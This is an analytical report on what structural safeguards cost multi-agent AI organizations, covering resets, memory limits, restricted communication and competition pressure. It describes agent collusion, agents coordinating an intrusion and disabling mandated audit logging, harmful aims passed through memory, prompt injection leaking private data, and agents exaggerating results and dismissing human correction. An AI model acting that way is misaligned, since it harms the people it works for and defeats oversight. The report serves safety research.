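# What structural safeguards cost AI organizations, and whether competition removes them

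## Structural safeguards and how to measure their cost

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI organization as a group of AI agents that take on different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. Each agent is a large language model with a role assigned by a prompt. One organization in the paper is a software team, in which a project-manager agent splits a job into tickets, and coder agents work on the tickets in parallel in a shared codebase and approve or reject each other's code. Another is a consultancy, in which manager, specialist and intern agents email each other until one of them writes a proposal for the client.

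A structural safeguard is a limit in the design of an AI organization, as opposed to a change in its agents' goals. The main ones are resets, limited memory, mixed models, resource caps and restricted communication. Each may make the organization slower, more expensive to run or worse at its work. A constrained organization, meaning one with structural safeguards, may therefore lose customers to an unconstrained one that uses equally capable models. How likely that is depends on the size of these costs, which depends on what one counts and compares.

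### Why limit a group of well-behaved agents

Developers mostly train and test language models one at a time. The worry about AI organizations is that many agents together may pursue an aim that no human set, even if each agent looks well behaved. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists such emergent goals among the risks of multi-agent systems, along with collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of the people they work for. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares a group of agents to a corporation, which can do things none of its members could do alone. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) formalizes the question of when a group of agents, each with its own prompt and objectives, acts as if it were one agent with one coherent goal. Its example is debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other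 to help a human judge. Debaters that collude are in effect a single agent whose objective need not be the truth.

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI used an unauthorized message board to coordinate an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, cites an investigation that counted about 1,200 communicating agents, more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 participants. In one of his own, much smaller experiments, agents exchanged maintenance and test reports before configuring a piece of software. A rule required audit logging to stay on, but they switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. He could analyze 485 of these violations. In 61 percent of them, several messages each gave enough support for the violation, so deleting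 only the most influential one left the violation rate in those conversations at 93 percent. Deleting the whole group of messages his method identified cut the rate across all 485 cases from 98 percent to 9 percent.

This is evidence that harmless-looking messages can add up to a forbidden act. It is not evidence that the agents shared an aim, because violations were most common, at 40 percent, when the set-up gave the agents an incentive, and fell to 13 percent under neutral conditions. Other experiments have found that organizations of aligned agents can behave worse than the same model working alone. Limits on the group are one possible safeguard, whether or not the agents share an aim.

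### What each safeguard should prevent

An agent's context consists of the instructions, history and tool results it can read while it works. A reset ends the agent's session and starts a new one with an empty context. The new session learns about the old one only from a handoff note, a written record that the old session leaves for it. Compaction is milder because the same session continues, with a summary in place of the earlier context. Resets are meant to stop plans that take a long time to mature. Delegation Risk Framework's *Coordinator Constraints*, an undated design guide with no named author and no tests of its advice, gives the example of an agent that remembers being caught at a scheme and tries another way next time. A reset prevents this by removing the memory, unless the handoff note passes it on.

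Limited memory restricts what an agent can store or look up. In the guide's example, an agent that assigns work learns that a task needs a component with a certain property, but not who asked for the task or what came before it. Because the agent can't see the other tasks, it has little information for planning a strategy across them.

Mixing models guards against correlated errors, which are mistakes that different agents tend to make on the same cases. If an agent that writes code and an agent that checks it run on the same model, the checker may overlook the same flaws as the writer. Copies of one model also share any odd preferences they acquired in training, which a model from another developer is less likely to have.

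Resource caps restrict money, computing time, steps and permissions. A spending cap limits the damage from an agent that goes wrong. Permission caps separate abilities that are dangerous in combination. The standard example is an assistant that can read private mail, browse untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. Instructions on a hostile web page can make it send the private data out. If the abilities are split among three agents, the same attack has to cross at least one connection between agents where a filter or a human can stop it.

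Restricted communication limits which agents may write to which, and in what form. The design guide recommends fixed fields, such as a task number, a component and a priority, instead of free prose, because they leave agents little room to conspire. Tomašev and colleagues propose firewalls inside markets of agents, so that an agent that runs code can reach an agent with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway. They also point out that agents are useful because they affect the world, and that any channel they use to do so can also transmit harm.

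In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about AI built from many limited services, gave a rationale that applies to most of these measures. He argued that whether several superintelligent systems can collude depends on their circumstances, disputing the assumption that they would inevitably do so and act as one. He listed six conditions that make deceptive collusion easier (A1 to A6) and six that make it harder (B1 to B6).

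| Eases collusion | Hinders collusion | Closest safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A1: few actors | B1: many actors | None |
| A2: partial collusion is enough | B2: collusion fails unless it is complete | Resource caps, if several agents must consent to an act |
| A3: similar actors, with shared histories and objectives | B3: diverse actors, with different histories or opposed objectives | Mixed models |
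| A4: free communication between any pair | B4: communication through limited channels | Restricted communication |
| A5: repeated decisions with observable actions | B5: single decisions with limited observability | Resets |
| A6: common knowledge of these circumstances | B6: no shared knowledge of strategically relevant circumstances | Limited memory |

Drexler did not write with these five safeguards in mind, and they fit his analysis unevenly. Resets match B5 well. Repetition helps conspirators because each can see whether the others kept their part and respond in the next round, which an agent with no history cannot do. Caps on money and computing time have no real counterpart, since they limit what a conspiracy can achieve but do little to stop one from forming. Having many agents is not enough to satisfy B1, because Drexler would for some purposes treat copies of one model as a single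 source of information.

Critics doubted that any of this would hold against systems much smarter than their overseers. If twenty such systems all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, they may find a way to cooperate that the designers did not foresee. Copies of a model may also have no reason to betray one another, and it may be impossible to restrict communication between agents that work over the open internet. Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some arrangements resist collusion, which an example of a failed arrangement does not refute. This reply is logically sound, but a firm choosing an arrangement needs to know how likely it is to hold, and Drexler's claim does not establish that.

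He also had in mind systems that answer questions, and that matters for cost. Such a system can start afresh at every question and lose little. An AI organization that spends several days on a piece of software has a history worth keeping, so the condition that comes almost free in Drexler's setting may be expensive here. (He thought that many of these designs were attractive on practical grounds anyway.)

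### Bounded multi-agent systems and their price

The position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) generalizes the idea. It defines a bounded agent as one whose information, architecture, resources or affordances (the actions open to it) limit how well it can pursue its objective. A bounded multi-agent system combines such agents through explicit interfaces that fix what each agent may receive, send and do. The hope is that the group will have the abilities a task requires, while no single agent has all the abilities a given harm requires.

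The paper's table of possible bounds lists ways to limit each component of an agent. Designers can restrict its perception by limiting data access and filtering inputs, its actions by withholding tools and permissions or imposing structured protocols, and its memory through context limits, fixed capacity or forgetting. They can simplify or compress its representation of the world. They can bound its planning with computing budgets, reward shaping and myopic training, which teaches the agent to pursue only near-term results, and its goals with narrow tasks, regularization and penalties for large side effects. Context limits, budgets, permissions and protocols are structural safeguards in the sense used here. Myopic training, reward shaping and side-effect penalties are not, because they change the agent's objectives. The table does not include mixing models, presumably because diversity is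 a property of a group rather than of a single agent. The paper discusses diversity elsewhere, as a condition for redundancy to be useful.

They acknowledge "reduced general capability per unit of compute". They consider this loss well worth accepting, but they argue so on principle, and they list a comparison of bounded and single-agent systems under equal budgets as an open problem. Several of their concessions suggest where the loss may be large. Coordination, communication and redundancy may use up whatever an organization saves by using cheaper specialists. A single agent that keeps everything in one context often does better on work in which each step depends on the last. An agent with too small a planning budget may follow a disastrously short-sighted policy on a long task, so a bound can create a hazard as well as remove one.

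Structural safeguards do not guarantee safety, even though their cost is certain. Hyland and colleagues note that an orchestrator, the agent that distributes the work, can become an unbounded agent at a higher level if it has access to everything. And even if each component satisfies its own contract, written P₁ to Pₙ, the whole system does not necessarily have the desired property G.

### Quality, money, and tasks that drop out

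The idea of measuring the cost of safety is older than AI organizations. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in LessWrong's online reference work on AI safety, defines an alignment tax as the extra developer time, extra computation or lost performance that comes with making a system aligned. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date, because an AI system can lose to a rival by being worse, more expensive or later. Both sources consider individual systems, but their distinctions also apply to organizations with some changes.

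A structural safeguard can lower quality at equal spending, because an agent that has lost part of its context makes more mistakes. It can also raise spending or cause delay at equal quality, as when an agent has to reread files after a reset to reach the same answer. Finally, it can make a task impossible at any level of spending. This happens if the task requires combining two sets of facts and no agent may see both sets or pass them on.

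Spending more on computation can partly make up for lost quality. In his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike therefore measures a drop in performance by the additional computation needed to offset it. If a model has to produce two answers each time so that the better one can be used, the tax is 100 percent. (He puts the tax at 40 percent when a tenth of all tasks need four answers, but counting only the additional answers, as in the first case, gives 30 percent.) However, in *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) found that common ways of using more computation to improve accuracy, such as taking a majority vote over many answers or having a model revise its own, produced small gains that rarely justified the expense.

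### The safeguard premium

The same authors supply the unit in which to add up quality and money. Let k be the cost of one attempt at a task and p the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the first success comes at attempt n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p, and the average number of attempts works out at 1/p. The expected cost of one success is therefore k/p. The safeguard premium is the percentage by which a safeguard raises that figure. With primes for the organization that has the safeguard,

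premium = (k′/p′) / (k/p) − 1.

In an invented example, an attempt without a safeguard costs $10 and succeeds 80 percent of the time, so each success costs $12.50. With the safeguard, an attempt costs $12 and succeeds 76 percent of the time, so each success costs $15.79. The premium is about 26 percent. Most of it comes from the cost per attempt, which rose by 20 percent, while the success rate fell by 5 percent of its former value (1.20/0.95 ≈ 1.263). Leike guesses that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers. The premium can also be negative, if a safeguard saves more by preventing failures than it adds in costs.

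The formula handles a single impossible task correctly. When p′ is zero, the cost per success is infinite, which Erol and colleagues take as the proper sign that the task is infeasible. In practice the firm would give the job to a person, so they cap the figure at what a human expert would charge. But an average over many tasks can hide the loss. A fall in the success rate from 80 to 76 percent may mean that every task has become slightly less reliable, or that the organization can no longer do four tasks in a hundred that it used to complete every time. The premium is 26 percent in both cases, but trying again helps only in the first. In the second, the average doesn't reflect the loss to a customer who needs one of those four tasks.

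The cost k should also include checking, because the firm has to recognize a failure before it can try again. It should include delay too, priced at what waiting costs the customer. That cost is close to nothing for a nightly data job but may exceed the cost of the computation for a live service. The formula omits the one-time cost of building the safeguard, which a large firm can spread over millions of tasks and a small one cannot.

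### The choice of baseline

The premium for a safeguard in an AI organization can be measured against either the same organization without the safeguard or a single agent that does the whole job. The two measurements can differ greatly because of coordination overhead, which is the extra computation, messages and time that several agents need compared with one agent on the same task.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that a single agent would do the job for $9 per success. The constrained organization, at $15.79, then costs 75 percent more than the single agent. But the unconstrained organization, at $12.50, already costs 39 percent more, and that 39 percent is the cost of having an organization. Suppose instead that the job suits a team and a single agent needs $20 per success. The constrained organization then costs 21 percent less than the single agent, although its safeguard still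 adds 26 percent to what the team would otherwise cost.

The right baseline for measuring a safeguard's cost is an unconstrained organization with equally capable models. A single-agent baseline helps with a different decision, whether to have an organization at all, and is relevant in a market where rivals use single agents. Many measurements of memory limits, team structures and budgets come from engineers who were trying to build better or cheaper systems, not test safeguards. These engineers often compare their systems with a single agent, so one has to subtract the coordination overhead before reading the result as the cost of a safeguard.

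Safety needs its own baseline. Shen and colleagues gave the same model to a single agent and to an organization, and scored both on business results as well as ethics, because a system that does nothing is trivially aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) uses a "single-agent reference band", which runs from a single agent given the plain task to a single agent whose prompt has two more sentences about its responsibility for safety. A team that lands inside the band behaves about as well as one aligned agent would. Some of the team arrangements tested also mention safety in their prompts, so without the two added sentences in the baseline, an improvement could come from the reminder rather than the arrangement. Few engineering studies include this control, because they have no reason to.

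### Private and social cost

All the figures so far are private costs, which the firm itself pays. The social cost also includes the harm the organization does to outsiders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt, successful or not, causes expected harm of $5 without the safeguard and $0.50 with it.

| | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $10.00 | $12.00 |
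| Success rate | 80% | 76% |
| Private cost per success | $12.50 | $15.79 |
| Expected harm per attempt | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Social cost per success | $18.75 | $16.45 |

The social cost per success is (10 + 5)/0.80, or $18.75, without the safeguard and (12 + 0.50)/0.76, or $16.45, with it. The safeguard therefore lowers the cost per success by 12 percent for a firm that pays for all the harm, but raises it by 26 percent, or $3.29, for a firm that pays for none. The two options cost a firm the same when it bears about 59 percent of the harm, through damages, insurance premiums, fines or lost customers.

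Below that share, competition works against the safeguard. Tomašev and colleagues expect careful agents to be at a disadvantage against reckless ones if safety checks make them slower and more expensive. The result may be erosion, the weakening or removal of a safeguard over time because keeping it puts its owner at a disadvantage. They propose a Pigouvian tax, the usual economic remedy, which charges whoever causes a harm roughly what it costs others. In the example, a charge equal to the expected harm would reverse the firm's choice. Setting the charge requires knowing the $5 and the $0.50, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that it may not yet be possible to estimate the risk of a long chain of agent decisions in advance.

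## Resets and lost context

Engineers already use resets, for reasons unrelated to safety, to keep an agent working well on jobs too long for one context. Most of the evidence on the drawbacks of resets comes from their experience. However, they design resets to pass on as much useful information as possible, whereas a reset meant to stop a long-running plan has to leave some of it out.

### From one session to the next

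Before a session ends, the agent saves its work to files and writes a handoff note. The harness (the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its context) then starts a new session. Anything that existed only in the old context is lost, including test results, the contents of files the agent had read, and its reasons for rejecting other approaches.

The new session begins with the standing instructions and the note. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a November 2025 post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a handoff for software projects that uses a progress file, a list of required features showing which ones work, and the change history from git, a program that tracks code. According to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026), the engineers stored the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, because their models were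 less likely to overwrite it than a text document.

Next, the agent has to work out how much has been done. This can take a while even with good notes, and if the notes are bad, the agent has to guess. Anthropic's engineers saw agents run out of context halfway through a feature, then spend substantial time in the next session getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would sometimes see that much was finished and declare the whole job done.

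Finally, the model has to rebuild its key-value cache, which stores the intermediate values it computes for each token (a word or part of a word) so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text at every step. *CliffCompaction* (2026), which presents a method for shortening coding agents' context, calls this cache the main memory and computing bottleneck in long sessions. The model must compute new values for a new context, except for opening instructions identical to the old ones.

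Rebuilding an agent's context after a reset costs little. InfoQ's *Claude Opus 4.6 Introduces Adaptive Reasoning and Context Compaction for Long-Running Agents* lists a price of $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.6, a Claude model released in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) puts cached tokens at a tenth of the base price. At those prices, rereading a 150,000-token context from the cache costs 7.5 cents per step. If a reset leaves the agent with 30,000 tokens of instructions, notes and files, processing them costs 15 cents the first time and 1.5 cents at each later step. By the third step, the total cost of reading the context is lower than it would have been without the reset. Reloading all 150,000 tokens would cost 75 cents and eliminate the saving.

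Compaction can look much like a reset. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, prompts the agent to write a "handoff summary for another agent", and after compaction the context holds little more than the original task, the summary and the latest action with its result. The difference that matters for safety is that the operator can decide what the next session receives at a reset, while compaction always carries over the agent's own summary.

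Repeated compaction also loses information. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each summary builds on the last, so it can only lose more of the original history. A new session that rereads the code itself does not have this limit.

Most coding sessions never reach this point. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents, found at least one compaction in 9.7 percent of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. A firm that imposed frequent resets for safety would therefore interrupt many sessions that would otherwise have kept their full history to the end.

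### How resets became unnecessary at Anthropic

In its earlier harness, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost coherence as its context filled and began to wrap up work before it was finished. Anthropic called this behavior "context anxiety" in an engineering post of March 2026. Compaction did not fix the problem because it did not give the agent a fresh context. Resets did fix it, and they became essential to the harness. According to the post, resets also complicated coordination, used extra tokens and added delay, but it gives no figures.

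The behavior largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, and the engineer removed the resets. The new harness ran in one continuous session with automatic compaction. One agent planned the product, another built it, and a third tested it. The builder worked on one feature per sprint. Before each sprint, the builder and tester agreed on what would count as finished, and the tester graded the result afterwards.

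This harness and a single agent both received a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200, according to the comparison table reproduced by the blogger yx-yan. The single agent's game did not respond to input, but the harness produced one that could be played. The extra money paid for planning, testing and a much larger product, with sixteen planned features, and not for resets, which this harness did not use.

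When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer took more away. The sprints went, and the tester moved from the end of every sprint to the end of the build. The planner stayed, because without it the builder attempted too little. A run that built a music production program took about four hours and cost $124, with the builder working coherently for more than two of those hours. The tester still found important features missing, such as audio recording. (The two products are too different for the fall from $200 to $124 to measure what the changes saved.)

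Part of the explanation is probably that the model uses long contexts better, since there is less reason to discard a long history if the model can find what it needs in it. InfoQ reported that Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent on a test of retrieving several facts from a million tokens of text, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 percent.

On Sonnet 4.5, resets had a negative safeguard premium, at least on long tasks, because a harness worked better with them than without them. Developers therefore had an engineering reason to use resets, and any protection against long-running plans was a side benefit. On Opus 4.5, resets still took time and tokens but no longer improved the work, so only their protective value could justify using them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight", and *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to remove such parts because they can hold back a model's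 performance. A firm that follows this advice can unintentionally remove a safeguard.

Anthropic has not published how much slower or more expensive Opus 4.5 was with resets than without them. Better models may be better at coping with a reset. With the same compaction set-up, accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, was 43 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 68 percent for Opus 4.5 and 84 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the gain to better choices about what to remember, though some of it must come from better searching.

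In its example from the game Pokémon, the older Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten organized files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. So as models improve, the benefits of resets stop outweighing the drawbacks, but each reset may also lose less context.

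A large project can survive constant resets. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Whenever an agent finished a task, the harness started a new session in a fresh container, an isolated computing environment. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel. The project cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session.

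Each new agent spent "significant time orienting itself", so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed guides and progress files, and he put much of his effort into tests that showed new agents what still needed fixing. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Lost context may have contributed, or the work may have reached the limit of the model's ability. We can't tell which, because there was no team without resets for comparison.

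### Engineering resets and safety resets

All these are engineering resets. They clear the context but keep notes, files and any persistent memory, and they are more useful the better they preserve the state of the work. A safety reset must also stop unwanted aims and plans from reaching the next session. This is harder because the same notes, files and memory that carry useful knowledge can also carry those aims and plans.

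*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent with a harmful aim can pass it through stored memory to later agents that had no such aim. Auditing the memory or removing the memory tool reduces the spread but does not stop it. An engineering reset that keeps the agent's files may therefore leave a plan intact.

A new agent can pick up an earlier agent's behavior even if nobody tried to pass it on. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instructed models to maximize profit in a simulated stock-trading firm while messages from others pressed them to favor the environment. The newer models followed the instruction when they worked from the start. When they instead took over after 30 steps by GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had drifted from the goal, several continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned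 to the goal in this test, but only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder one where the instructions required a change of goal partway through.

These models inherited the full history, so the experiment is stronger evidence for clearing the context than against using handoff notes. In the harder test, many models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares the earlier agent had bought for the old goal. Neither clearing the context nor using handoff notes changes the work an earlier agent leaves behind, so that agent's goal can persist in it.

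In the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, 27 agents with their own computers pursue shared goals for up to eight hours a day. After every 40 actions, an agent chooses what to add to its memory file, and it summarizes the file when it grows too long. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich observed that agents commonly forgot things and repeated work, or kept a conclusion but lost the doubts about it. In the next session, they then treated the matter as settled.

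The agents once offered a benefits eligibility tool to the charity Heifer International and received a polite, probably automated rejection. They recorded it in memory as evidence that the tool was useful, to be mentioned in future messages. By the end of the campaign they were telling people that the charity's teams used the tool for more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Another time, they spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When humans told them so, they took the correction for an attempt to deceive them, and a history of the Village later praised them because they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". The notes now included an attitude towards human oversight. Kozobarich doesn't report that later agents acted on it, and many Village records go unread, so this is evidence that notes can pass on such attitudes, but not that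 much harm results.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) also found that compaction, which summarizes an agent's context, can silently drop standing rules that the agent reliably obeys when it can see them. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organization's own policies than for hard safety norms. Keeping the rules word for word took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero, with some exceptions. In a safety reset, the operator supplies the goal and the rules afresh each time and never relies on the agent's account of them, which adds almost no overhead.

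Controlling the rest takes more work. The operator has to limit what the note may contain, inspect the files and decide which memories survive. Commercial design is moving the other way. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps a complete log of events outside the context. An agent can search the log, go back to a particular moment or reread what led up to an action. Anthropic keeps the log because nobody can know in advance which details a later step will need. That is a good reason, and a human investigating an incident would want a log too, but a safety reset would achieve little if the new session could read all of it.

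### What restricted notes cost

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing a reset with no note. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted each one partway through and replaced the history with a summary about a tenth as long. Another run of the same agent then had to finish the task with no more actions than the original run had needed from that point. The agent succeeded in 56.7 percent of cases across the twelve models that wrote summaries, and in 68.5 percent with summaries from the best of them, Claude Opus 5.

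For the coding tasks, they also tested the agent without the summary, either giving it the half-finished files or making it start from scratch.

| Progress at interruption | Files and summary | Files only | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

The summary made little difference early in a task, but later it raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points. If every attempt costs the same, withholding the summary would raise the cost per success by 25 percent at the halfway point and by 20 percent at three quarters. The files helped more than the summary, especially late in the task, when an agent starting from scratch had few actions left.

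Search tasks leave no half-finished product for an agent to resume from. The agent's findings exist mainly in its context, and Chen and colleagues found that the summary gave a large benefit at every stage. Even with the summary, success fell from 52.9 percent after an early interruption to 34.6 percent after a late one. Restricting notes should therefore harm an organization that does research or gives advice more than one that writes software. A researcher agent could save its findings to files, but those files would serve as notes and need the same inspection.

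These percentages probably overstate the loss for an ordinary firm, which would allow the agent extra steps to recover. They may understate it for long projects, because the coding tasks averaged only about 19 rounds of action and result. A project that lasts weeks contains more decisions that can't be understood from the code alone.

The failures were much like those in the AI Village. Among failed runs, the agent repeated completed work 18 percentage points more often when the summary omitted something critical. It tended to stop too early when a summary presented a guess as fact. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) notes that rebuilding one missing result may mean repeating several of the steps that led to it, so recovery can also be slow.

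A restricted note could still be useful if it recorded the model's progress. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4.1, on 36 tasks that required it to scan a repository and reach a numerical target. The model succeeded on 44.4 percent of the tasks when it had a memory of its earlier searches, and on 72.2 percent when the harness also kept a structured record of candidates and verified progress. Such a record can consist of identifiers, counts and test results, which an operator can check with a program. It leaves little room for a plan.

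Counting tasks suit this format unusually well. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in software development over months, "the plan survives, the *why* does not" after compaction, and agents propose things that already exist. A note with fixed fields would drop the reasons by design. Reasons keep a new agent from undoing a sensible decision, but an old agent could also use them to argue for an aim of its own. I know of no filter that keeps the useful reasons and reliably blocks such arguments, and none of these experiments offers one. A human could review the reasons, but the time spent would belong in the safeguard premium.

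### Agents that learn on the job

Some agents keep notes for future tasks as well as the current one. A safety reset that clears these notes destroys what the agent has learned since it began work.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measured this on three business platforms. One agent could store troubleshooting strategies and procedures in a folder that it kept from task to task, while the other started fresh every time. Memory raised the success rate on all three platforms. On ServiceNow, which companies use to manage internal requests, it also cut the cost per task by 43.7 percent, mainly because the agent didn't have to explore the platform's interface again. Starting fresh there therefore cost 78 percent more per task (1/0.563 ≈ 1.78), before counting the lower success rate. On GitLab, a platform for software projects, memory made tasks slightly more expensive.

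Anthropic found that a memory folder also helped on another web research test, though by less, raising Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4 to 67.2 percent. If each attempt had cost the same with or without the folder, each success would have cost about 11 percent more without it.

Agents don't yet make full use of what they store. *MemoryArena* (2026) tested them on chains of sessions in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as planning a group trip around several people's preferences. Agents with memory systems that scored well on existing memory tests still completed few of these tasks. The AI Village agents likewise wrote down lessons they had learned, then rediscovered the same lessons. If future agents make better use of stored information, losing it in a reset will do more harm.

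Some of what an agent learns should not be kept. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent may store a clumsy workaround as standard procedure and so never find a better one, or record a user's mild preference as stronger each time it rewrites its memory, until it acts against what the user wants. Clearing the memory would remove these errors, but also the useful lessons. A firm could avoid the worst of this trade-off by keeping the procedures it has reviewed and tested and deleting the rest. It would then bear the cost of a review each time the agent learned something, instead of the cost of relearning it after every reset.

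### The cost of a reset schedule

A simple formula shows how the interval between resets affects their cost. Let s be the time a new session needs to get oriented, q the chance that it lacks something it needs, R the time it takes to recover that, and H the hours of useful work between resets. Then

overhead = (s + qR) / H.

Suppose that orientation takes 0.1 hours (six minutes) and that one reset in five loses something that takes an hour to recover. Each reset then adds an average of 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3 hours of work. The overhead is 30 percent with a reset every hour and 3.75 percent with one every eight hours. If computing costs rise in proportion to working time and the success rate stays the same, these figures are also the safeguard premium.

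The values are invented, but the compiler project gives an idea of a realistic H. If all sixteen agents had run day and night for two weeks, 2,000 sessions would have averaged 2.7 hours each. At 0.3 hours lost per reset, the overhead would be about 11 to 13 percent, depending on whether the 2.7 hours include the lost time.

Restricting the notes raises q and probably R. If half of all resets lost something that took two hours to recover, each reset would take up 1.1 hours on average. The overhead would be 110 percent with hourly resets and about 14 percent with resets every eight hours. In this example, a firm could tolerate strict notes or frequent resets, but hardly both.

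The formula assumes that q and R do not depend on H, but a longer session has more to lose. If recovering a loss takes half as long as the session itself, R is H/2, and the overhead becomes s/H + q/2. With the original values of s and q, the overhead of an eight-hourly reset is then 11.25 percent instead of 3.75 percent, and no interval brings it below 10 percent. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that compaction at fixed intervals often falls in the middle of a subtask and erases information that the model still needs. A reset between tasks, as in the compiler project, should therefore lose less than one at a fixed interval.

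The formula omits the time the old session spends writing the note, the time someone may spend checking it, and the time other agents may spend waiting for the reset agent to recover. It also omits the skills lost when the operator clears what an agent has accumulated, and losses that nobody notices, which are worse because they lower the quality of the result instead of adding time. The formula also leaves out the benefits of a short context, such as steps that take less compute and, for some models, better work. For Sonnet 4.5, those benefits alone made resets worthwhile.

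It also doesn't include a term for safety. In the first example, resetting every eight hours costs an eighth as much as resetting every hour, but it also gives an agent eight times as long to develop a plan within one session. None of these experiments measured how long a harmful plan takes to mature, so a firm can't use them to determine which interval is short enough. In an AI organization, an agent that has lost its context may also relearn the plan from other agents that kept theirs, unless the operator resets them all together or limits what they can tell one another.

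## Restricted communication between agents

Limits on communication can keep a reset agent from relearning an old plan. They may also keep agents from spreading a harmful instruction or forming a joint plan in the first place.

Under the strictest rule, each agent works alone, and a program or another agent collects the results. A milder rule lets agents write only to a coordinator, which hands out the work and passes on what the others need. With ten agents, this leaves ten links instead of the 45 there would be if every agent could write to every other. A designer can also permit a few chosen links, such as a chain in which each agent hears only from the one before it.

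An operator can also restrict the messages themselves by capping their length, allowing only fixed fields, or requiring language that humans can read. Requiring readable messages rules out a faster alternative. Most agents write to each other in ordinary language anyway, but researchers have built agents that exchange internal numerical states instead, and these run several times faster.

### Success rates and turns

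Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the no-contact team, an aggregator joins the agents' outputs without comparing them. In the centralized team, agents exchange messages only with a coordinator. In the decentralized team, every agent debates with every other. The hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct links between agents. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. All configurations had the same prompts and tools and a matched computing budget, so that none could win by computing more.

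On five of the benchmarks, the teams' success rates differed from the single agent's by these percentages:

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | No contact | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
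| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On command-line work, the no-contact team gained 1.7 percent and the centralized team lost 19.2 percent. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration for command-line work and software repair, so the smaller differences in both may be due to chance.

Measuring the effect of limiting communication requires comparing teams with each other, which the averages over all six benchmarks allow. Overhead is the percentage of extra turns a team takes compared with the single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

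| Arrangement | Success rate | Turns per task | Overhead | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 15.5 |
| No contact | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 30.8 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 54.7 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 59.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 98.0 |

Cutting all links in a decentralized team lowers the success rate from 47.7 to 37.0 percent, but it also reduces the number of turns per success by 44 percent. Removing the direct links from a hybrid team reduces turns per success by 39 percent without lowering the success rate. Routing all messages through a coordinator, instead of letting agents talk freely, increases turns per success by about 9 percent. If turns are a fair measure of cost, the first two limits have a negative safeguard premium.

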